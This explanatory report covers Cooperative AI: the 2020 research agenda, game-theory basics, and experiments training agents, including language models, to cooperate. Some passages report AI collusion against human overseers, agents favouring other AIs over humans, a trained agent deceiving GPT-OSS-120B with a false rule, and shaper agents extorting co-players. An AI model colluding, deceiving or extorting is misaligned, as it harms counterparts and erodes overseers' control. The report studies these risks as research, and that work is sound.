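# Cooperative AI: the research agenda and the training of agents to cooperate

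## The 2020 agenda and the problem it set

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how artificial intelligence can help people, machines and organisations reach outcomes that are better for all of them when their interests partly conflict. Cases range from two self-driving cars that need the same lane to governments deciding whether to share data on a disease outbreak. An announcement for a research workshop used the name and outlined the programme in September 2020. The full agenda followed in December, when Allan Dafoe, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, published a long paper with seven researchers at the AI company DeepMind. Much of the work since then has involved training software agents to play small games of the kind economists study, so the report first explains some game theory.

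### Why sensible players defect

In a game, each player's result (its payoff) depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. Chess is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as in most trade, traffic and politics. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, though the outcome may still be bad for all of them.

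Researchers in this field mostly build their agents by reinforcement learning. An agent acts in a simulated environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. A training procedure then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. This produces a policy, usually a neural network, which the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has seen. The other agents in the same game are an agent's co-players. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward of 1 is worth d now if it comes in the next round, and d² if it comes in the round after that.

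The standard example of a mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the co-player cooperates, a player gets 1 point for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. If the co-player defects, the player gets −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Defecting is better by half a point either way, so both players defect and get 0, though each would get 1 if both cooperated. Games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all do so, are called social dilemmas. More information does not help here, because both players already know everything about the game. Talking does not help either, because players can break a promise to cooperate without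 penalty.

A binding promise helps if it is conditional. Suppose one player visibly commits to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and can no longer get 1.5 by defecting against a cooperator. People find such promises hard to make without courts and contracts, but they may be easier for software to make, as Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) explain in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. If two programs can read each other's source code, it is an equilibrium for each to cooperate only when the other's code is identical to its own. This equilibrium is fragile, because even a trivial difference in the code ends the cooperation. A more robust program cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its co-player and copies what it does. Two such programs always end up cooperating.

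Repeating the game can produce cooperation without a binding promise. Under the strategy known as grim trigger, a player cooperates until someone defects, and defects in every round after that. Against this strategy, a player who keeps cooperating earns 1 + d + d² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − d). A player who defects earns 1.5 immediately and 0 in every later round. Cooperating therefore earns at least as much as defecting when 1/(1 − d) is at least 1.5, or when d is at least 1/3.

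The more famous strategy, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then repeats the co-player's last move. Dafoe and colleagues list it as an equilibrium in which every threat is credible, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that it is not one. With the payoffs above and any d above 1/3, a player who has just suffered a defection does better to forgive than to retaliate. Forgiving restores a payoff of 1 per round, while retaliating makes the player's payoff alternate endlessly between 1.5 and −0.5.

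Repeating a game does not guarantee cooperation, even when the threat to punish defection is credible. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, so players may settle on that instead. If both players know which round is the last, cooperation can unravel from that round back to the first. Some games are played only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example. They also describe a model in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. In that model, a gradual change in the parameters could change the group that sustains cooperation from every player to none.

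### What the agenda asked for

Dafoe's co-authors were Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. They complained that machine-learning research had spent too much of its effort on games with no room for cooperation, such as backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. To check this, they sorted papers by keyword and counted citations. In machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They acknowledge that the sorting was rough, and 10–15% is still a minority, so the counts show little more than that machine learning leaned further towards pure conflict than neighbouring fields did.

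"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" attributed the field's focus on two-player zero-sum games to their being easier to solve. In these games, the strategy with the best worst case is also an equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find it quickly. In mixed-motive games, that strategy need not be part of an equilibrium, and equilibria can be hard to compute. Mixed-motive games are also far more common, at least in theory. If two players have two options each and only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

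The agenda sorts the skills that cooperation needs under four headings and uses a small game to show what each is for.

Understanding means taking account of what others know, want and will do. For example, suppose two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Row gets 1 if they work on the same problem, −0.1 from working on C alone and 0 from working on D alone. Column prefers C whatever Row does. If Row knows this, both choose C and both get 1. If Row doesn't know this and thinks the chance that Column will choose D is above roughly 48%, Row chooses D and works alone.

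Communication matters in the stag hunt because a hunter who knows the payoffs still doesn't know what the other will do. Each hunter gets 1 if both hunt stag, −1.2 for hunting stag alone, and 0 for hunting hare. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile only for a hunter who is at least 55% sure the other will too. An announcement solves this problem. If one hunter says "stag" and is believed, the other will also hunt stag, so the first does best by following through.

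Talk no longer solves the problem in Chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, both get 0. Each driver will announce that they mean to go straight and pretend not to hear the other. Commitment breaks the deadlock because when one driver visibly cannot turn, the other must choose between swerving for 0.5 and crashing for 0. This prevents the crash but gives the larger payoff to whoever committed first.

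Institutions, the fourth heading, are the norms, rules and authorities that change the game. The example is again the prisoner's dilemma, which a society can repeat, link to other dealings or alter with penalties. With the payoffs above, any fine over 0.5 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the co-player does. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that changing the game is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

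### Vertical and horizontal

Alignment researchers try to make an AI system pursue what the person behind it intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" coordination problem between a human principal and a machine agent, in which the human's wishes take priority. They define cooperative AI as work on the "horizontal" problem of coordination among several principals, each with aims that deserve weight. Researchers in this field take the agents' basic preferences as given and study how the agents can do better together.

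Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proves this for games in which each person, or principal, hands all decisions to one agent, as passengers do when their cars choose the route. The paper shows that there is a game with two players and two actions in which both agents share their principals' preferences exactly and respond perfectly to each other, yet the only equilibrium loses almost all the welfare at stake.

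Conitzer and Oesterheld give a more unsettling example, in which both agents are almost perfectly aligned with the same human goal. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two levels, and people care only about that quality. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for having chosen the lower level, which they split if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 10. Agents have the same incentive to undercut each other at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2. Common learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own payoff would end up there too. Adding more quality levels can bring the agents arbitrarily close to perfect alignment without changing this result.

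Taking preferences as given has its own drawbacks. It ignores whether the preferences are worth serving, so two agents that have both misread what their owners want can cooperate perfectly and leave their owners worse off. It also leaves out making agents kinder or less spiteful, which might be easier in practice, and it does not say which cooperative outcome to choose. The 2020 agenda treats the search for joint gains as a fairly well-defined problem once the situation and the agents are fixed. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, including Dafoe, 2021) gives reason to doubt that. In one of its games, the players get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 and 2 if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. A player who wants the highest total picks B, and one who cares most about the worse-off player picks S. Maximising the product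 of the two payoffs means tossing a coin to decide between the two outcomes. Two companies could each train an agent on a defensible idea of fairness, and the agents would earn nothing together if those ideas led them to choose differently.

### Is cooperative skill a good thing?

Dafoe and colleagues concede that progress in their field could do harm. People who cooperate well can do so at others' expense, as when criminals use reputation systems on the dark web or bidders rig an auction. Skills that help agents cooperate, such as knowing a co-player's weak points, sending messages that others believe and making binding commitments, also help a blackmailer. Cooperation often rests on punishment, and groups have often learned to cooperate under pressure from rivals, so it may be hard to train agents to cooperate without also training them to punish and compete.

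Their baseline hypothesis is nonetheless that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm, and they give three arguments for it.

The first argument is close to a matter of definition. Cooperation benefits the cooperators and harms outsiders only as a side effect, so if everyone has the skill, the direct gains should usually exceed the harm. But the definition doesn't limit that harm, and a price-fixing cartel typically costs its customers more than it earns its members. The skill could also be "widely shared" among a million AI systems that bargain well with one another, while people are left out of every bargain. *Cooperation with and between AGIs (2022)*, a blog post, warns that such systems might check and balance each other and still behave towards humans like an unchecked government. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduced a cooperation test for language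 models, leaves open how to build these skills without enabling collusion against human overseers. By contrast, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) counts the same ability as a safeguard, since cooperating AIs could jointly restrain a power-seeking one. The first argument seems sound where everyone affected can take part in the deal, but weak elsewhere.

Dafoe and colleagues next argue that coercive skills cancel out. If two chess players both train, the balance between them barely changes. Similarly, if both sides get better at making threats, neither gains, while improvements in cooperation add up. They say this holds best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive threats, they appeal to deterrence and note that nuclear weapons have not brought the world more destruction.

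This is the weakest of the three. The gains cancel only if they are roughly equal, and nothing ensures that rivals will get equally capable AI. Preparing threats also takes resources, even when the threats balance. Better commitment can even leave both sides worse off than before. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand, and then no division can satisfy both, as in a game of Chicken where both drivers have thrown away their steering wheels. The evidence for deterrence is a single run of history, and the 2020 agenda itself mentions that the Cuban Missile Crisis nearly ended in catastrophe, at a time when diplomatic messages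 could take more than 12 hours to process.

The third argument is historical. Single cells gave way to organisms, and tribes to cities and then states, so larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than small parasitic ones. That may be true, but it counts an empire that outlasts its neighbours by absorbing them as a success. Dafoe and colleagues also grant that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions, which is not reassuring if AIs are one group and people another. *Cooperation*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, warns that AI systems that learn to cooperate through rivalry between groups may come to favour other AIs over humans.

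Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the field. In a March 2022 talk in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) series, Jesse Clifton, a research analyst at the Foundation, and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London, argued that general improvement in cooperative skill is the wrong target, because understanding others makes it easier to deceive them and an agent that can commit to peace can also commit to a threat. They wanted "differential progress", meaning work on skills that reliably raise welfare, but admitted that this requires a way to define and measure such skills, which they had only begun to develop. Dafoe and colleagues had already suggested some candidates in the agenda, though only as questions. Costless talk may favour cooperation, since listeners can ignore a channel that does not benefit them, and contracts that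 need everyone's consent seem safer than commitments one party can make alone.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

In a *Nature* commentary of 4 May 2021, Dafoe and co-authors announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. Its mission is to support research that improves the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity. The prospective trustees listed on its first web page included Dafoe, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

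Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the commentary in the Alignment Newsletter, agreed with its goals but was less sure of its method. The commentary favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning for cooperation between AIs. Shah thought it might work better to use human judgments to fine-tune a large language model to be cooperative.

Early funding went mostly to theory and reinforcement learning. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave its first major grant, $500,000, to Vincent Conitzer's new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which works on game theory for advanced AI agents; the Center on Emerging Risk Research added $3 million. The foundation's list of grants, last updated in December 2024, has twelve entries worth a little over $3 million in total. They include support for a multi-agent learning group at Oxford, a small project on opponent shaping (training an agent to influence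 what its co-players learn) and a contest built on Melting Pot, a test of how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. The first grant on the list to concern language models is $450,000 for measuring how they negotiate and deceive.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also changed what research it funds. It now asks for work on propensities (what a system tends to do) as well as capabilities (what it can do), a distinction it draws in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*. This goes beyond the 2020 agenda, which took preferences as given. Another of the Foundation's calls seeks research on how far the differential development of beneficial cooperative skills is possible.

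## Training self-interested agents to cooperate, 2018 to 2026

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of a fixed environment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma this usually ends in mutual defection, even though cooperative equilibria exist. Early in training, each agent acts more or less at random, so it responds to cooperation much as it does to defection. Defecting therefore earns the other agent more reward now without reducing its later reward, and training makes both agents defect more often. Once both defect nearly all the time, neither gains by cooperating alone, so both keep defecting.

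Foerster, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), using a version of the game that pays each player −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs.

### Changing the reward

One remedy is to change the rewards that agents are trained to maximise. If every agent receives the sum of all rewards, the dilemma disappears, because cooperating raises the total whatever the co-player does. Rewards can also include a penalty for inequality. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, defecting against a cooperator opens a gap of 2 points, so a penalty of more than a quarter of the gap leaves the defector with less than it would get by cooperating.

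These methods suit a developer who trains all the agents, but they are much less suitable when the agents have different owners, since a company has little reason to build an agent that values a rival's profit as highly as its own. Training on summed rewards also leaves an agent unable to defend itself. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained agents to divide items between them. Agents that maximised the summed reward did well with one another, but selfish agents exploited them, and they never learned to retaliate. An inequality penalty does give an agent a reason to stop cooperating with a defector, since mutual defection at least gives both agents equal rewards, but this leads to the mutual defection that the training was meant to prevent.

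### LOLA and the co-player's next step

Opponent shaping leaves the agents selfish but trains them to influence what their co-players learn. Retaliation lowers an agent's immediate reward, and the agent benefits later only if the co-player changes its behaviour. Independent learners don't take that change into account.

Foerster and colleagues called their method LOLA, after the title of their paper, which they presented at a conference in 2018. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of the agent's and the co-player's policies (the numbers that training adjusts), and V₁ and V₂ for the total discounted reward each can expect. An independent learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise

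V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the step an independent learner in the co-player's place would take next. The symbol ∇₂V₂ stands for the change in θ₂ that raises the co-player's return fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The step depends on θ₁, because what the co-player learns depends on how the agent treats it. For small steps, the agent's update works out as

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

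The first term is ordinary learning with step size δ. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent gains from a change in the co-player's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's own policy redirects the co-player's learning. The second term favors answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, because the co-player then gains more by learning to cooperate.

Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat at 81% for LOLA agents and 20.8% for independent learners. The rewards are more reliable than these probabilities, because if a fifth of the independent pairs had settled into mutual tit-for-tat, they would have averaged about −1.8, more than they did. An agent also gained by adopting LOLA even if its opponent did not. It averaged −1.28 against an independent learner, which averaged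 −1.54, and both did better than two independent learners playing each other.

LOLA needs the co-player's parameters, which a rival is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from behaviour, in a game where each agent gains by picking up any coin but hurts the other by taking coins of the other's colour. When agents had access to the parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters, compared with 50% for agents that ignore colour.

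The larger obstacle was the amount of computation. The second term contains a second derivative for every pair made up of one parameter from each agent. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes LOLA impractical for language models. The network in the coin game had only 32 hidden units.

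LOLA is also inconsistent, because a LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is an independent learner, which is false whenever the co-player uses LOLA too. Timon Willi and colleagues examined this problem in *COLA* (2022).

Chris Lu and colleagues removed the second derivatives in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022). They treated each episode of the original game as one move in a larger game, in which the agent picks its next policy. The agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its reward over many episodes while the co-player learns. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), the resulting agents commonly exploit independent learners but learn to reciprocate when they train against each other.

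### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues reduced opponent shaping to a change in one number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action becomes more or less likely according to its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the agent's average from the same situation. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at step t, A₁(t), with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × [the sum of γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k) over all earlier steps k].

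A₂(t) is the co-player's advantage at the same step, γ is the discount factor (written d earlier), and β sets the weight of the extra term. The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for the agent so far, with recent steps counting most. Training favours actions that help the co-player if things have gone well, and actions that hurt the co-player if they have gone badly.

Take β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose a generous act is worth −0.5 to the agent and +1 to the co-player. If the agent's advantage one step earlier was +1, the sum is 0.9 and the extra term is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The total weight is 0.31, so training reinforces the generous act, although it cost the agent something. If the earlier advantage was −1, the weight is −1.31 and training discourages it. A selfish act with the opposite values gives the reverse:

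| | Earlier advantage +1 | Earlier advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous act** (−0.5 to agent, +1 to co-player) | 0.31 | −1.31 |
| **Selfish act** (+0.5 to agent, −1 to co-player) | −0.31 | 1.31 |

In repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 16 rounds, Advantage Alignment produced policies that closely resembled tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's extra term is built from products of the two agents' advantages. Advantage Alignment therefore has much the same effect as LOLA, but doesn't need second derivatives or the co-player's parameters.

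The formula is crude in that its sum counts the agent's past results whatever caused them, so an agent that has just hurt itself by a blunder gets the same push towards retaliation as one that has been cheated. Another of the paper's theorems shows that the extra term is zero if the agents are already at a Nash equilibrium. The method therefore will not disturb stable cooperation, but it will not disturb constant mutual defection either, because that is also an equilibrium.

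### Language models in three games

In November 2025, Piche and colleagues used three two-player games of ten rounds each to test whether language models also need to be trained to cooperate. They might not, because they learn from human writing and their developers already train them to be considerate.

The first game was a prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B, so that a model could not simply recall the original. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divided hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item was worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both could see all the values. Each player claimed an amount of each item, and if the claims exceeded the supply, the players shared it in proportion to their claims.

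Trust-and-Split adds hidden information and communication. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both claim coins. If both claim all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins less gives them all up, the average is 50. Each player gets the winning hand about half the time, so both would do better on average if they reported their hands honestly and let the winner take the coins.

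Ordinary reinforcement learning made every Qwen, Llama and Gemma model tested greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them became less cooperative over training. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly but still claim every coin.

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, using Advantage Alignment. During training it played half its games against its current self and half against earlier versions. They did this eight times with different random seeds. The average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split were:

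| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on summed rewards did best among themselves, but against greedy agents they did worse than if they had been greedy too. Advantage Alignment agents gained less together than summed-reward agents did, but lost only slightly to greedy ones. They also took more than an equal share from the summed-reward agents, which never retaliate, so they had learned to cooperate when it benefited them. The results in Split No-Comm were similar. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 with each other, about 86% of the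 maximum, while greedy pairs averaged 82.5.

A harder test is to freeze an agent and train a new one purely to beat it. Piche and colleagues first did this to GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to exploit it, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, fell for a similar trick in a single run. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so the test is weak evidence about what stronger models would accept when given time to think. When the frozen agent had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent found no better strategy than cooperating.

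However, the method was not reliable. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, which would put the other six at about 46 points. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down into malformed text. If β, the strength of the extra term, is too large, agents can also increase the term by making their own advantages negative, which defeats its purpose.

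Advantage Alignment also needs the co-player's rewards during training, though not afterwards. A company can meet this requirement by training its agent against copies of itself, as Piche and colleagues did. The requirement would be a serious obstacle to learning from live dealings with other companies' agents, because those companies may not want to reveal what each deal was worth to them.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

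In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) traced how selfish agents that try to manipulate each other come to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their learning-aware agents observe a co-player over many episodes and update their own policies more slowly than it does, so they can see how their behaviour affects its learning.

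Such an agent learns to extort an independent learner. It makes cooperation the learner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gain. Meulemans and colleagues then trained two extortionists against each other. Each had made cooperation the other's best reply, so both moved towards cooperation and their strategies became fair.

The agents have to learn extortion before they can learn to cooperate. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because no agent could watch another learn and so discover that its own behaviour made a difference. Adding independent learners fixed this. The learning-aware agents moved from defection towards extortion by playing against the independent learners, and then to cooperation by playing against each other.

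This account also explains why two LOLA agents cooperate if each looks a few learning steps ahead, but do badly if each looks many steps ahead. A LOLA agent models its co-player as an independent learner that starts from the co-player's current policy. After a few steps, the modeled learner still resembles the real co-player, which is also trying to shape others, but after many steps it has become easy to exploit, and both agents learn to extort.

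Meulemans and colleagues got similar results in a simplified version of Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river. Compared with agents trained by earlier methods, their agents shared the cleaning more fairly with each other and left more of it to independent learners. But the approach still depended on some agents learning faster than others, which developers would have to arrange.

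Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed that split. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas using a small recurrent network, which processes the whole history of a game as it unfolds. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. Each fixed strategy was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of co-player they faced.

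To do well against such a mixture, an agent must work out during the game whom it is playing and adjust. Learning this quickly within each game leaves it open to extortion. Training changes its network slowly between games, so the same agent is both a fast and a slow learner. Across 10 random seeds, agents trained by either of two reinforcement-learning methods came to cooperate with each other.

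Two further experiments support this explanation. Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies in one and told the agents whom they were facing in the other. The agents collapsed into mutual defection both times. The second result is stronger evidence because those agents met just as many kinds of co-player but no longer had to work out which kind they were facing.

Weis and colleagues also built the process up in stages, but it was less steady. With the more standard of their two training methods, pairs of extortionists first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection.

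Weis and colleagues suggest that this could carry over to large language models, which already adapt to what they read and learn from very varied text. That is plausible, but they tested only small networks on one game. Experiments by Piche and colleagues show that variety in earlier training is not enough by itself. Their language models turned greedy when trained against themselves with ordinary reinforcement learning, and playing against earlier versions did not prevent it, perhaps because those versions were too alike.

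### Shaping as exploitation

Extortion leads to cooperation only if both agents can extort each other. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) gave this ability to only one agent. They trained two copies of a 2-billion-parameter language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator 0. One copy learned independently, updating after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total payoff across them.

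Two independent learners got 1.00 each per round. The shaper got 3.96, and its co-player got 0.10. The co-player did worse than a victim of ordinary extortion, who still gains something from cooperating. It could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by defecting, but its training had led it to cooperate with an agent that almost always defected. In Chicken, the shaper got 2.98 and its co-player got 1.01.

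The same technique helped when the players' interests coincided. In a stag hunt, 90% of independent pairs ended up hunting hare, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, each player got 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also got the shaper to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they had to double its reward for mutual cooperation. When they instead gave it the sum of both players' rewards, it cooperated but its co-player defected.

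These were small games in which each model could say only one word, and the attack required the victim to keep learning from its interactions with the shaper. A deployed model whose parameters stay fixed is not vulnerable to this attack, though it can be exploited in other ways, as GPT-OSS-120B was.

### More than two players

Nearly all of these results come from two-player games, where an agent that answers defection with defection punishes the defector. In a larger group, the agent may not know who defected, and if it stops contributing, it also hurts those who cooperated. Two-player games also leave out coalitions, partner choice and reputation.

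Advantage Alignment extends to larger groups by summing the extra term over all co-players. Duque and colleagues tried it on Commons Harvest, in which seven agents eat apples that grow back only where other apples remain nearby. Five copies of their agent, playing with two exploiters, scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0, while the best of the other methods scored 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may well have done worse.

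Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, tested Advantage Alignment in a simulated economy that has five companies and three investors by default. The companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change, and the investors decide which companies to fund. The original settings hardly created a dilemma, since even investors who cared almost only about environmental scores did not change the outcome. The researchers therefore multiplied by 70 the parameter for how strongly spending reduces climate risk. Advantage Alignment then produced the greatest total wealth, with less spending on climate than the other methods. This is evidence that the method works with eight agents, but it is not a forecast of how real markets would behave.

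## Testing cooperation with unfamiliar partners, 2021 to 2026

An agent that cooperates with its training partners may fail with strangers. Machine-learning systems often do worse in conditions that differ from those they trained in, a problem called distribution shift. In a multiplayer game, the other players are part of those conditions because they affect the results of the agent's actions. Replacing them therefore changes the agent's environment, even if the map and the rules stay the same.

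A company that makes self-driving cars doesn't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road, surrounded by human drivers and rival models, or will sell so well that they mostly meet each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents this example and introduces a set of tests for the problem.

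### How Melting Pot works

Each test scenario in Melting Pot combines a game world with a background population, a group of agents the researchers have already trained. Developers train their own agents, called the focal population, in the same game world. They may use any method and train for as long as they like, but never with the background population. The two groups then play together while the focal agents' policies stay fixed. The first version had 21 game worlds and about 85 scenarios.

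Clean Up, the river-cleaning game mentioned earlier, shows what the scenarios test. Seven players earn 1 point for each apple they eat. The apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and stop growing once pollution passes a threshold. A player has to leave the orchard to clean, so each would rather eat while others do the work. Melting Pot tests agents in this game in three main ways:

- **Focal majority.** In one scenario, four focal agents play with three background agents that eat and never clean. In another, six focal agents play with one newcomer that cleans only while at least two others are cleaning. Two cleaners would usually be the most efficient number, but if one of the three goes back to the orchard, the newcomer leaves too, and one cleaner can't keep up. The focal agents do best if they accept a third cleaner.
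- **Focal minority.** Three focal agents join four background agents that switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps. The newcomers should clean while the others eat, and eat while the others clean. In one version the background agents eat first. A focal agent that had learned grim trigger would treat this as defection and stop cleaning for good.
- **All copies of one policy.** Seven copies of the same agent play together. A policy that only eats scores badly here, and so does one that only cleans. This mode involves no strangers, but it reveals groups that depend on a few members to do all the cleaning.

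### Whose reward counts

A population's score is the mean return of the focal agents only. If six focal agents earn 10 each and two background agents earn 40 each, the score is 10, although the mean for all eight players is 17.5. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) explain that the total return of all players would not work as a score across the whole set of tests, because it is always zero in zero-sum games.

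A population can score well by exploiting strangers, and in some scenarios that is the intended solution. In one scenario based on the prisoner's dilemma, a single focal agent joins seven agents that nearly always cooperate, and Leibo and colleagues write that a rational focal agent should exploit them. Agents trained with A3C, a standard learning algorithm, scored 30.9 there when trained on their own reward and 5.7 when trained on the group's reward.

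Leibo and colleagues therefore propose two secondary measures, neither of which affects the main score. The first is the mean return of the background agents, which shows whether the focal agents have harmed them. The second is how equally the background agents share their gains, from near 0 when one agent gets everything to 1 when all get the same.

### The 2021 results

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. They trained one version of each on individual reward and, except in zero-sum games, another on collective reward, the group's average. On average, agents trained on collective reward did worse with strangers than those trained on individual reward, even though collective reward might seem the obvious way to produce cooperative agents.

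In a sixteen-player version of Commons Harvest, a game in which overeaten apple patches stop growing back, V-MPO agents trained on collective reward averaged 65.7 apples each with their training partners, while those trained on individual reward averaged 16.3. When two of the sixteen players were strangers who overharvested and attacked others, the collective-reward agents' average fell to 24.5, and with six such strangers it fell to 13.4. The individual-reward agents stayed at about 16 throughout, since they had been overharvesting from the start.

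Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that agents trained on collective reward meet only cooperators in training, so they never learn to deal with defectors. That fits Commons Harvest, but it can't explain every result. In a stag hunt, a single OPRE agent joined seven background agents that mostly hunted stag. There was nobody to exploit it, yet it scored 16.4 when trained on collective reward and 34.1 when trained on individual reward. Leibo and colleagues also mention that when all agents share the reward, it is hard to tell whose actions earned it, and some agents learn to do little. That problem may matter more in the stag hunt.

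Clean Up was the main exception. These are the average returns of V-MPO's focal agents:

| Players | Trained on individual reward | Trained on collective reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seven training partners | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Four focal agents, three that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Six focal agents, one that cleans if another does | 65.8 | 250.5 |
| Three focal agents, four that mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
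| Three focal agents, four taking turns (eating first) | 93.9 | 159.3 |
| Seven copies of one policy | 0.9 | 13.5 |

Agents trained on individual reward did not learn to keep the river clean, so they had nothing to eat when they played only with each other. The collective-reward agents did better in every row, but their return fell by 85% when three of the seven players never cleaned. It fell even further when all seven players were copies of one agent, which suggests that some agents had specialised in cleaning and others in eating during training.

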